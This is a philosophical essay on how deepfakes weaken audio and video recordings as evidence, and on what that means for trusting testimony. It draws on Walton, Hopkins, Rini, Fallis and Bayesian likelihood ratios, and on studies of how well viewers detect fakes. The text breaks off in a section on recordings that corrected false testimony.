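# Relying on testimony when audio and video recordings stop being strong evidence

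## Testimony, perception and the special standing of recordings

People learn about events they did not witness mainly from what others tell them and from recordings, such as photographs, audio and video. For about a century, recordings have let people check what others told them, almost as if they had been present themselves. Deepfakes weaken that check. A deepfake is a recording that someone makes or alters with AI to show something that did not happen, and then passes off as real. (Some philosophers use the word more broadly, for any video made with the help of deep learning, including harmless ones.) How people should form beliefs about distant events under these conditions is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Answering it requires understanding what made recordings trustworthy and how trusting a recording differed from trusting a speaker.

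In early 2022 a deepfake video appeared to show the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, urging his country's fighters to lay down their arms and surrender to Russia. Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, lists it among the malicious uses of the technology. A viewer abroad might have come across it on her phone without knowing anyone who was in the room. If a stranger had merely written that Zelenskyy had told his troops to surrender, she would have wondered who the stranger was. With the video she seems not to need to ask about the source, because she watches Zelenskyy say it. Philosophers have argued for some forty years about whether recordings really do remove that need, and why.

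### Believing what others say

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any spoken or written statement by a person or institution that something is so, not just statements made in court. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) sets out what relying on testimony involves. Hardwig begins by observing that he holds countless beliefs without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding.

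Hardwig considers a case in which person A has evidence for a proposition *p*, while person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. He argues that B then has good reasons to believe *p* too, though they are evidence that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for *p*. What B learns about A does not strengthen the case for *p* itself. When each person in a chain trusts the next, the chain supports *p* only if someone at the end of it has the evidence. B's position is one of epistemic dependence, which means having good reason for a belief only because others have the evidence or the competence for it.

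Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics article on charmed particles, short-lived products of high-energy collisions. It is three and a half pages long and has 99 authors. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through millions of pictures from the detector, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that showed charm. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Hardwig concludes that if anybody knows what the article reports, then either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole knows it.

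Hardwig's main argument that such belief is rational is that, if only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, people would become less rational the more their culture knew. This is a strong reason to think that depending on others must sometimes be reasonable, but it helps much less in deciding when. Hardwig grants that a layman can spot only the more obvious frauds, and that he checks one expert mainly by asking another, which lengthens the chain of testimony and leaves him still dependent on it. He also observes that a layman's suspicions about a speaker's motives (that he is lying, or covering for his peers) matter more than a colleague's, because a colleague can test the argument itself.

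The viewer of the Zelenskyy clip depends on others in a more ordinary way than this. A witness in the room would have had no special training, only a better position. Hardwig also gives an example of this kind of dependence, in which a service station attendant checks the oil and tells the driver, who has not looked, that it is fine.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a hearer, such as the driver, needs in order to have the right to believe a speaker. Hardwig's formula requires good reasons to think well of the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* frames the issue as whether the hearer must have beliefs about the speaker's reliability, or inductive support for them. In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, called reductionism,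 trust in testimony reduces to ordinary inference from experience. Elizabeth Fricker, a prominent recent defender, asks the hearer to watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence instead of simply taking his word. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, by contrast, thought that nature disposes people to believe one another, and pointed out that trust is strongest in children, who have the least experience to base it on. C. A. J. Coady revived Reid's view in the 1990s. Its defenders, now called non-reductionists, grant the hearer a default right to believe what she hears, though she can lose that right.

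A driver who takes an attendant's word that her oil is fine loses her justification through a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Rini (2020) notes in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that there are two sorts. Some defeaters are evidence against the claim itself, such as the oil light coming on when she pulls away. Others undercut the person who made the claim without being evidence against it, such as her remembering that the attendant never opened the bonnet.

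In daily life the two camps often reach the same verdict. *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony* (Faulkner, 2002) disputes the common assumption in the field that hearers mostly lack reasons for accepting what they hear. Their background beliefs about the kind of testimony, the situation, the speaker's character and the likely truth of the claim guide them all the time. Rini doubts that her argument requires settling the dispute. She relies on the idea, which both camps can accept, that a person who makes a statement implies that she is sincere and competent, and that anyone who often misleads others gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. The camps reach different verdicts when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker, which is nearly the case when an anonymous account posts a clip.

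### Why a photograph seemed different from a report

The boldest theory of what a photograph is comes from *Transparent Pictures* (Walton 1984), which holds that in old photographs "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves." Rini introduces the theory with two pictures of Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese, which British troops had stolen from the Chinese Imperial Summer Palace. Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl painted the dog in 1861, and William Bambridge photographed her in 1865. On Kendall Walton's view, someone who looks at the photograph sees Looty herself across time, much as someone with a telescope sees things across space, while someone who looks at the painting sees only a representation of her.

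Walton's reasons are better than his conclusion makes them sound. If Looty had turned her head, the photograph would have been different. The painting might have been different too, but only because Keyl would have noticed. A change in the scene affects a photograph without having to pass through anyone's mind. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, agree that this difference is important but reject the conclusion Walton draws from it. They argue that a process counts as seeing only if it carries information about where the object is relative to the viewer. A mirror does this, since its image changes when the object moves relative to the viewer, but a photograph does not. If someone carries a picture of her grandmother across the room, her position relative to her grandmother changes and the picture stays the same. The objection is convincing, though *Seeing Through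 Photographs* (2021) defends Walton's claim in full.

The positive half of Cohen and Meskin's paper matters more for the viewer with her phone. They take their notion of information from the philosopher Fred Dretske, whose model is an instrument. A thermometer carries information about a room because

P(room is at 72°F | it reads 72°F) is much greater than P(room is at 72°F | it does not read 72°F),

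and because the reading would have been different had the room been warmer or colder. None of this depends on what anyone believes about the thermometer. Photographs, on their account, carry information of this kind about how things look while carrying none about where those things are, which makes them useful to people who could never get into a line of sight.

An accurate portrait carries such information too, but nobody gives portraits the same weight as evidence. Cohen and Meskin attribute this to viewers' beliefs. People recognise photographs as photographs and believe that, as a class, they carry information about how things look, whereas they recognise portraits as paintings and believe that paintings may or may not. In their reply to a critic, *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, they again argue that part of the value of photographs is that people can tell they are the kind of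 thing that carries information. Drawings can have the same standing if viewers hold the right beliefs about them, as birdwatchers plausibly do about the illustrations in a bird guide. The special status of photographs therefore depends on how people have used cameras and on what viewers take for granted about photographs. If viewers stopped assuming that photographs carry information, photographs would lose that status, even if every one they saw were genuine.

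Hopkins makes a stronger claim in *Factive Pictorial Experience*. Looking at any picture, a person sees things in it, such as a frozen river or a dog in a park. Hopkins claims that when the picture is a traditional film photograph, this experience is factive, meaning that it cannot misrepresent the facts, provided that every element in the process works as it should. Perceiving is also factive. If someone perceives that the bus is full, then it is full, and if it turns out to be half empty, she only seemed to perceive it. In film photography, light from the scene marks the film, chemicals develop it, and light from the print reaches the viewer's eye. People make choices along the way, about the angle or the exposure, but the image never depends on what anyone thought was in front of the lens. A courtroom sketch does depend on what the artist thought was there, so an artist who hallucinates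 an extra stenographer will draw one.

Photographs do mislead. Overexposure bleaches colours, a lookalike passes for a royal, a retoucher removes a disgraced official from a balcony. Hopkins replies that in every such case either the process or the viewer's reading of the image has broken some norm of proper working. He adds that these norms (how much light should reach the film, how the lens should focus) can be stated without mentioning accuracy, so the claim is not true merely by definition. This seems right as philosophy, but it helps the viewer of the Zelenskyy clip very little. A deepfake is no counterexample to Hopkins, because the process he describes never took place. His guarantee holds only if that process took place and worked properly, and the viewer cannot tell from the picture whether it did. Hopkins concedes that there is often "an element of gambling" in the viewer's reasoning,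 and adds that people gamble in this way about most things they believe.

Cavedon-Taylor (2013) argues in *Photographically based knowledge* that photographs give perceptual knowledge, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge. Anyone who forms a belief about Looty from Keyl's painting relies on Keyl's skill and honesty, just as she would if Keyl had described the dog in words. With Bambridge's photograph she relies on neither, and believes what she sees unless she has a reason not to. *Photographic Phenomenology as Cognitive Phenomenology* (2015) adds the psychological claim that people form beliefs from photographs without inference, as they do about things in front of them.

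If non-reductionists are right, people may believe speakers by default too, and the photograph then seems to lose its advantage. Cavedon-Taylor accepts in his survey that the psychology is the same in both cases. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Moran, he finds the difference in the defeaters, the facts that would undermine the belief. If it emerges that a speaker never meant his words as a statement of fact, there is nothing left to believe, whereas a picture of a park is as good a piece of evidence as before even if it emerges that the photographer never meant it as a true record. Photographs can also contain things that the photographer failed to notice, such as a stranger in the background, as Habgood-Coote (2023) points out in summarising this literature in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. Evidence of this sort, which a person may accept by default, much as she accepts what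 she sees, without first checking anyone's honesty, can be called near-perceptual evidence.

In Berlin, Rini saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of the Temple of Concordia at Agrigento, in Sicily. She had been to Agrigento, and something in the painting seemed wrong to her, though she could not say what. When she later looked up a photograph, she saw that Klenze had painted an impossible view, with the temple and town in the wrong positions relative to each other. She immediately trusted her memory over the painting. Rini takes this to illustrate how perceptual evidence ordinarily trumps testimony, and she thinks it plausible that video and audio have the same authority as still photographs.

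The example is good, but it does not isolate the photograph's authority as neatly as she suggests. The photograph agreed with what she already half remembered. Presumably nobody had a motive to fake a picture of a Greek temple, and the gallery's own text, itself testimony, confirmed that Klenze had moved things about to please the eye. Without those supports, the case would be closer to the Zelenskyy clip, a single recording of a disputed event that many people had an interest in inventing.

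### Once viewers know about manipulation

The worry that photographs might lose their standing is older than deepfakes. In 2000, not long after consumer digital cameras appeared, Barbara Savedoff wrote that if people came to alter photographs as often as not, faith in photography would "slowly and painfully" weaken, and a major difference between how people think of photographs and paintings might all but disappear. Rini quotes the passage as a forerunner of her own concern.

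Savedoff's condition is about how often people actually alter photographs, while Hopkins thinks the condition that matters is how often viewers believe they are looking at a fake. If some digital photographs support factive experience, the existence of others that do not doesn't change that. But a viewer who cannot tell the two kinds apart may stop treating any of them as a guide to the facts if she believes that fakes are common. Cohen and Meskin's account also makes the viewer's beliefs matter, since on their view a person treats a picture as evidence only if she believes that it, or its kind, carries information. The real rate of fakery can be much higher or lower than people imagine. A viewer who greatly overestimates it will throw away good evidence, even if Hopkins's guarantee still holds for each genuine photograph.

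Hopkins also finds two ways in which digital photography might fall short even when nobody tampers with the image. First, some cameras have a single colour sensor at each point and estimate the missing colours from neighbouring points, so to that extent their photographs are not factive about colour. Second, and more fundamentally, if engineers design a system partly so that people can change what appears in the image, there may no longer be a norm of proper working that secures the truth of the result. Hopkins leaves open whether designers have done this with digital photography, but deepfake generators are clearly designed to let people change what appears.

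Cavedon-Taylor suggests that the spread of deepfakes could itself be a defeater, a reason for viewers to doubt recordings whether or not they actually do. It would be an odd defeater because it concerns recordings in general rather than the clip at hand. A shopkeeper who hears of a forger in the county does not have to refuse every banknote. How much the general fact should weigh in a particular case depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clip is if the event happened than if it did not.

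If the defeater is strong enough to end the default, there are two easily confused accounts of what a recording becomes. Rini thinks that recordings would have the same standing as paintings. A clip would be one more piece of testimony, only as credible as its maker's reputation warrants. Cavedon-Taylor had already gone further in 2013, in a passage that Rini quotes. He wrote that if awareness of manipulation thoroughly erodes trust, one might conclude that a belief based on a photograph is rational only if the viewer has positive reasons to think the photograph was reliably produced. Such knowledge would be inferential and, he adds, not testimonial.

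Whether treating a clip as testimony really differs from treating it as a basis for inference depends on the dispute about testimony that Rini thought she could leave aside. If the clip on the viewer's phone is now testimony, and non-reductionists are right about testimony, she still has a default right to believe whoever posted it until she finds a particular reason for doubt. If the clip is a basis for inference, she has no such right and first needs premises, for instance that the clip appeared on the president's own channel, or that reporters in Kyiv heard the same speech. For a reductionist the two accounts are nearly the same, because testimony was always a matter of inference, as Habgood-Coote remarks. Fricker's hearer, who watches every speaker for signs of dishonesty, would treat the clip with the same vigilance.

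On either account the viewer is now worse off, and in one respect for the same reason. If a recording is only as reliable as the person who presents it, it cannot settle a dispute between people who present rival recordings. Rini therefore fears for what she calls the epistemic backstop, the role of recordings in correcting false testimony and discouraging it in advance. Habgood-Coote denies that trust in recordings was ever purely perceptual, because viewers always relied on the social practice of making and publishing them to work properly, and so depended on many people rather than one. Others prefer to make recordings trustworthy again by technical means, or advise viewers to suspend belief until better evidence arrives. All of them accept that viewers can no longer treat a clip simply as something they have seen, but they disagree about what should replace that default trust.

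## How much evidence a recording provides once fakes are common

A viewer who can no longer take a clip at face value can still use it as evidence if she has some idea how strong that evidence is. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Don Fallis (2020) offers a way to work this out and argues that deepfakes make even genuine videos weaker evidence than they used to be.

### Information and false positives

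Fallis borrows his measure from Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studied how signals come to carry information. A signal R carries the information that a state of affairs S holds if the signal is more probable when S holds than when it does not:

P(R | S) > P(R | not-S).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving a signal when S is true divided by the probability of receiving it when S is false. It measures how much information the signal carries about S, and a ratio of 1 means none. Information in this sense can be false, since a signal that usually accompanies S will sometimes occur without it. The amount of information also depends on who receives the signal. If a viewer cannot tell genuine videos from fakes, they are the same signal to her, and a genuine video carries no more information than a fake.

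Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, thinks an analogy from Fallis conveys the idea best. Coral snakes are venomous, but some species of king snake have very similar colouring and no venom. A predator learns less from seeing this colouring where these king snakes are common than where there are none, although the coral snakes are just as venomous. Similarly, viewers learn less from a genuine video where fakes are common, although the video itself is no less accurate.

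Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a politician took a bribe, and then sees a clip that seems to show him taking it. If he took the bribe, the chance that such a clip would reach her is 0.5, since many bribes go unfilmed. If he didn't, the chance is 0.001, because convincing fakes are hard to make. The clip is therefore 500 times as probable if he took the bribe as if he didn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 500 to 99, a probability of about 83%. If fakes become easy to make and the chance of such a clip without a bribe rises to 0.05, the ratio drops to 10, and the same clip raises the probability only to about 9%.

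A clip becomes weaker evidence as faking gets easier because the number of fakes grows while the number of genuine clips stays the same. Out of 10,000 politicians like this one, 100 took a bribe, and 50 of those appear in genuine clips. Of the 9,900 who took nothing, about 10 appear in fakes when faking is hard, and 495 when it is easy. Genuine clips therefore make up 50 of about 60 clips when faking is hard, and 50 of 545 when it is easy.

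More cameras would not restore the strength that recordings lose as evidence when fakes are common. If every bribe were certain to be filmed and the clip certain to reach the viewer, the 0.5 would become 1 and the ratio would only double, from 10 to 20. Fakes can raise the chance of a clip without a bribe by a much larger factor, because that chance started so close to zero.

How much the loss matters depends on what the viewer believed before. If she already thought it as likely as not that the politician took bribes, the clip takes her to 99.8% when the ratio is 500 and to 91% when it is 10, a difference she may never notice. Recordings therefore lose most of their force on improbable claims, the claims for which people most want a recording. In principle, two independent clips with a ratio of 10 each would raise the probability of the improbable bribe to about 50%, and a third would raise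 it to about 91%. But someone who can fake one clip of a meeting can usually fake it from three angles, in which case the three clips are hardly better evidence than one.

### Where the false positives come from

In the example, the recording became weaker evidence only because one probability rose from 0.001 to 0.05. This is the probability that, if the politician took no bribe, someone would fake a clip of him taking one and the clip would reach this viewer. It is different from the share of fakes among all videos, so millions of synthetic cat clips would not change it.

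The total number of fakes still matters indirectly, as a sign of how easy faking has become. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports Fallis's view that people trust video and audio partly because faking them has been expensive and slow. In Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis adds that once people use a technology to share information, anyone with an interest in deceiving them has a motive to misuse it.

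Two recordings that look equally real can provide different amounts of evidence, because people have more motive to fake some events than others. Suppose a viewer abroad sees a clip of Zelenskyy ordering his troops to surrender. If he had really given the order, she would almost certainly have seen a recording of it, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If he hadn't, many people would still have wanted the world to think so, and 0.3 is a plausible guess at the probability that she would see a fake. The likelihood ratio is 3, so if she initially thought there was a 1% chance that he had given the order, the clip should raise that to about 3%. A clip of him visiting a hospital could come from the same generator and look just as real, but few people would gain anything by faking it, so she can reasonably believe it even before anyone examines the footage closely.

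### Whether viewers can tell

Looking closely can still help. If a viewer judges a clip to be real, her verdict multiplies the likelihood ratio by the chance that she would judge a genuine clip real, divided by the chance that she would judge a fake real. If she judges by tossing a coin, this factor is 1, so her verdict adds no evidence.

In early work from 2021 by Nils Köbis and colleagues, described in *Can deepfakes manipulate us* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), participants did no better than chance at detecting deepfakes and overestimated their own ability. Generators have improved a great deal since then, but viewers, perhaps surprisingly, do a little better than chance.

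Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips on everyday subjects in health, the environment or entertainment. Half were camera footage and half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and participants correctly classified 62.5% as real or fake. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video, who got 60% right. Their fakes were made by generating a clip from a written description (with Veo 3), animating a still image, or "outpainting", which extends real footage beyond the edges of its frame. In *Is this real*, published in January 2026, people judged 63% of videos correctly. The table shows how much evidence a verdict of "real" provided in each study.

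| Study and type of fake | Genuine clips viewers took as real | Fakes viewers took as real | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, current generators | 63% | 38% | 1.6 |
| *Is this real*, deepfake videos | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, from a written description | 64% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, outpainting | 64% | 51% | 1.3 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, from a still image | 64% | 21% | 3.0 |

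For the bribe clip at a ratio of 10, a viewer who judges clips as well as the average participant in Xue's experiment should move from 9% to about 14% if she thinks the clip looks real. If she thinks it looks fake, she should move to about 6%. Inspection gives her some evidence, but even a clip that looks real leaves her far below the 83% she would have had when fakes were rare.

Viewers did better in *FakeParts* (2025), where 80 people labelled 20 clips each and got 75.3% right. Some of the fakes were easy to spot because their visual style had obviously been altered. Clips from Veo 2, Google's earlier generator, were harder to spot, as were small edits inside otherwise genuine footage. The small edits are more worrying, since a faker may be able to incriminate someone just by adding an envelope to his hand.

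Genuine recordings also lose credibility. Viewers in Sarfraz's study recognised real footage of natural scenery as real only 48% of the time. Participants called fewer than half of all the clips AI-generated, which does not support the paper's conclusion that people lean towards assuming a synthetic origin. They seem to have been suspicious mainly of scenery. Each of these percentages is also weak evidence on its own, because the study used only two fake clips for each combination of method and theme.

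Confidence is a poor guide to who judges well. Xue's participants were on average 64% certain of their verdicts, which almost exactly matched their accuracy, but certainty varied much less than accuracy did. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right and were 62% certain, while the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right and were only 67% certain. Some of the difference in scores is luck. On 18 clips, chance alone would spread people's scores by about 11 percentage points (one standard deviation), and the actual spread was about 14, so many people in the bottom quarter were probably unlucky rather than bad at judging. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did score better, but they also overrated themselves by more.

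Results for voices vary widely. In *Can You Tell It's AI*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 openings of scam calls to 22 listeners. Two men and two commercial synthetic voices read the same scripts, including every "um" and pause. Listeners got 37.5% right, which is worse than guessing, and often felt fairly sure when they were wrong. They also report that listeners' sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell human from synthetic voices, was near zero, though accuracy that far below half should produce a clearly negative figure. With so few listeners and only four voices, neither number is strong evidence.

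Listeners were much better at spotting clones in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of the voice-cloning system Qwen3-TTS. When they had to choose between a clone and a genuine recording, they picked the clone as real in at most 35.6% of rounds, while guessing would give 50%. For three rival systems the figure was 9% or less. The clones reproduced the voice but not the background sounds or the way people speed up, slow down and get worked up when they talk. These listeners had a genuine recording for comparison, which someone who hears a single clip on her phone does not.

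A listener can also ask whether a recording of a public figure sounds like him. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings of 100 public figures and judged whether both voices belonged to the same person. When a real recording was paired with a clone of the same voice, 41% of the answers were that the voices belonged to different people. Clones were more convincing in a 2025 experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), where listeners matched a clone to its speaker about 80% of the time but could tell whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time. So a voice that sounds slightly off is some evidence against a clip, although a cold or a bad line can also change how a real voice sounds.

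Participants asked to tell real from fake knew to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed has not been told to and is probably paying less attention, so the accuracy figures are more likely to overstate than understate how well people detect fakes in everyday viewing. The philosopher Hyska describes what has been lost in terms close to those of Hopkins. Video used to be factive, meaning that what it showed had happened, and people could tell by looking that they were watching video and not another kind of moving picture that lacked this guarantee. Synthetic video is not factive, and people can no longer reliably distinguish it by looking from video that is.

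### True beliefs that could easily have been false

Suppose the clip is genuine, the viewer believes it, and fakes are rare enough to make her belief highly probable. She may still not know what the clip shows. This doubt comes from a well-known example in epistemology, in which Henry drives through countryside full of barn façades, built to look like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and tells his son that it is a barn. He is right and his eyesight is good, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade.

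Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, applies the fake-barn case to recordings. Derek, a radiologist, checks a patient's scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour, unaware that a hacker has added deepfake tumours to every other scan in the batch. Casey watches only genuine videos on YouTube, but the site's algorithm is also queuing deepfakes that she could not tell from genuine videos. Both hold true beliefs but could very easily have held false ones on the same basis. Matthews supports the scan example with an experiment in which radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90% of the time. Even after the researchers told them about the fakes, 60% of the doctored scans still misled them.

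The argument rests on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's conditions for knowledge. On his view, a person knows something only if her belief is true, owes its truth to a significant degree to her abilities, and is safe. A belief is safe if there is no close possible world (no way that things could easily have gone) in which she forms a false belief on the same basis. A world is close if little would have to change to reach it, even if it is improbable. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but it would win if a few numbered balls fell differently. So on this view the holder doesn't know before the draw that her ticket will lose, however confident she is entitled to be.

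Matthews then changes the cases so that Derek's batch contains only one doctored scan and Casey's recommendations only one deepfake. The chance of error is now tiny, but the world in which Derek opens the doctored file is still very similar to his own, so on Pritchard's condition he still lacks knowledge. Matthews thinks people who watch videos online are in roughly this situation, and concludes that Pritchard's theory leads to scepticism about knowledge from online video in general. Harris goes further and holds that knowledge is threatened even where there are no fakes, if the environment is the kind in which they would probably exist.

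The argument is weakest where it moves to a single fake. Matthews says that Henry would probably count as knowing if the area had only one façade, because it would be so unlike the original story's county full of façades, whereas a world with one deepfake is much like ours. But how close a believer comes to error depends on the believer's own situation, not on how much that situation resembles ours or an earlier version of the story. Henry could have glanced at the one façade as easily as Derek could have opened the one doctored scan, so either both know or neither does. If neither does, one film set could prevent anyone in a county from knowing by sight that something is a barn, which is hard to accept.

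John Greco, another philosopher who explains knowledge through abilities, has a theory that avoids the problem. He requires only that beliefs formed in the person's environment almost always be true. Matthews accepts that on this weaker condition, Derek and Casey know when there is one fake but not when there are many. On Greco's theory, then, whether they know depends on the number of fakes, as it does for Fallis.

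The dispute over knowledge also matters less than it seems to for someone deciding what to believe. If a viewer may rightly be 99.9% confident in a clip, she has the same reason to act on it whether or not her belief counts as knowledge. Matthews also considers the reply that people pay attention to where a video comes from, and answers that fakes are getting harder to detect by eye and ear. This doesn't address the reply, because a viewer who checks which channel published a clip is not relying on how it looks or sounds.

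### How well the safeguards hold

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information videos carry, but deny that the reduction is serious. In their example, the probability that a video of a politician committing a crime is true falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio shrinks ninefold, compared with fiftyfold in the bribe example. Whether the actual reduction is closer to ninefold or fiftyfold is an empirical question, and they think Fallis has given no reason to expect the larger one.

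Their own reasons for hope come from biology, where mimics are common but signals mostly remain reliable. They describe four safeguards. Nestlings beg honestly because both they and their parents want them fed. Funnel-web spiders competing for a web signal their weight by vibrating it, and a light spider cannot shake the web as a heavy one does. Other signals, such as the peacock's tail, stay honest because faking them puts a greater burden on the animal than sending them truthfully. Finally, some animals punish cheats, as when rhesus monkeys harass a group member that finds food and keeps quiet about it.

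They argue that photography has all four. People who share family albums or photos of holiday lets want the pictures to be accurate as much as viewers do. Cameras are largely automatic, which limits what anyone can change in the process. Faking a picture requires more skill and effort than taking one, and news organisations severely punish photographers who doctor their work.

The argument from effort has weakened the most. In 2022 Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, skill in editing and dubbing, considerable time and a lot of good footage of both people involved. By late 2025 Xue's team could make its fakes by typing descriptions into commercial generators and keeping the most realistic results. Filming a real glacier now takes more effort than generating a fake one. Atencia-Linares and Artiga had conceded that if honest and dishonest pictures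 become equally easy to make, photographs may lose their force as signals and viewers may come to react to them differently. The argument from the limits that cameras impose has weakened in much the same way, because a generator needs no camera.

Common interest still protects a great many recordings, though less evenly than they suggest. Their examples include eBay, where a seller with a chipped vase had a reason to post a flattering picture even before AI. When the event is in dispute, this protection is missing, since whoever circulated the surrender clip did not share Ukrainian soldiers' interest in accuracy. The threat of punishment is also uneven, because it restrains a news photographer, who has a name and a job to lose, but does very little to deter someone posting anonymously from another country.

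As evidence from the hard cases, they report that most viewers quickly saw through the Zelenskyy deepfake. Viewers may have spotted flaws in the picture, but they could equally have doubted the video because the order was so unlikely. Someone who initially gave the order a 1% chance of being real had good reason for doubt before noticing anything wrong with the picture.

They also argue that trusting videos could still be rational even if fakes came to outnumber genuine ones, as long as the fakes were mostly harmless. If most of them showed cats in funny situations, people would end up with a few false beliefs about cats, but this would matter little compared with everything they learned from the other videos. A signal is reliable in this broader sense if responding to it is beneficial on average.

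This changes the question from what is probably true to what is useful to trust. A viewer may reasonably enjoy a cat video without asking where it came from, but that does not make it likely that the cat did what the video shows. Averages are also the wrong guide for a viewer who can sort videos by subject. She can trust clips of cats and doubt clips of presidents, so the harmlessness of cat videos gives her no reason to trust the others.

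Fake images and videos of animals can also do harm. Particle's *The creatures born from code* describes how Alexander Lees, a biodiversity researcher who uses observations uploaded by the public to study bird migration, found a photograph of a willow tit that he recognised as AI-generated from its deformed feet and beak. He and staff of the platform iNaturalist have warned that such images could contaminate the databases. Popular Science reports that researchers writing in the journal *Conservation Biology* worry that AI wildlife clips give people mistaken ideas of how animals behave. These harms are modest, but they affect a kind of evidence that people trusted because nobody seemed to have a reason to fake it.

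Their last and most interesting argument is that deepfakes work only while people trust videos. If trust collapsed, fakers would gain nothing and would stop, so the proportion of fakes should settle at a level where honest recordings and fakes coexist. This is a good reason to think that video will not become worthless, but a much weaker guide to where the balance will lie, which could be at a ratio of 500 or of 3. The argument also assumes that every faker wants to be believed. Harris describes propagandists who flood people with incompatible stories until they hesitate to believe anything. Such propagandists lose nothing when trust in video falls.

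### Which events are worth faking

The remaining disagreement is about numbers that nobody has measured. Experiments with equal mixtures of real and fake clips measure how well people tell them apart, but not how often people fake recordings of a given kind of event. Fallis's model includes that rate, but not what determines it.

People who fake recordings have reason to choose claims that their audience already half believes. The example treated the viewer's starting probability and the chance of a fake as separate quantities, but a rumour that a politician takes bribes raises both. A viewer who then sees a video that seems to confirm the rumour should consider whether someone made it because of the rumour.

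Technical quality may matter less than people assume when someone decides whether to make a deepfake. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that the believability of visual misinformation does not necessarily depend on its technical polish. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found inconclusive evidence on whether they persuade people in any way that other misinformation does not. Many of the experiments did not compare the deepfake with anything else, such as a false story in plain text. If a written lie does nearly as well, fewer people will bother to fake a video, and fake recordings will be rarer than the ease of making them suggests.

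Fakers also have to consider who else would have witnessed the event. A president who orders an army to surrender does it in public. If the order were real, other broadcasters would carry it within the hour, and the chance of finding no other trace of it would be perhaps 1 in 100. If it were fake, one would expect to find none. Finding none therefore divides the odds that the order is real by about 100, which far outweighs the clip. The model can easily account for this, but only if the viewer counts the missing reports as evidence. If a politician is supposed to have made a remark in a private room, and only one phone recorded it, the viewer should expect no other reports whether or not the recording is real. She then has only the clip and whatever she knows about the person who released it.

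## The view that weaker recordings make testimony weaker too

If viewers can no longer rely on a clip, they will usually turn to what people tell them about the event. Rini argues that this testimony will become weaker evidence too, because speakers tell the truth partly for fear that a recording will contradict them. If she is right, deepfakes also weaken beliefs about events that nobody filmed, including the beliefs of people who never watch videos.

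### How recordings hold speakers to the truth

Fear of a reputation for dishonesty or incompetence gives even people with little good will a reason to be sincere and to know what they are talking about. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, illustrated both kinds of bad reputation when he testified to a US House committee in February 2019, calling Trump a cheat and himself a fool.

Reputation only restrains a speaker if other people can find out that he misled them. Rini thinks recordings help them do so in two ways. In what she calls acute correction, someone produces a recording that contradicts earlier testimony. Her main example is the tape that ended Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974. Nixon denied for months that he had known about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, and his aides told the public he was innocent. But he had secretly recorded conversations in the Oval Office,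 and after resisting in court for a long time he handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Supporters who had vouched for him felt betrayed, and he resigned within weeks.

A smaller case from 2016 follows the same pattern. A reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm and pulling her away from the candidate. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured the incident. Reporters then found two videos from different angles that showed him doing it.

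Recordings can also correct honest mistakes. Thousands of people saw the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963 but disagreed about the shots, and investigators used Abraham Zapruder's film to decide between them. The journalist Max Holland thinks the film also misled the investigators, who assumed that it covered all three shots when Zapruder had started filming after the first. According to Daily Philosophy's *Deepfakes, deception, and distrust*, defenders of Prince William used footage to dispute a report by the news agency PA Media that he had compared Africa and Asia with Europe as places of war and violence. He mentions neither Africa nor Asia in the footage.

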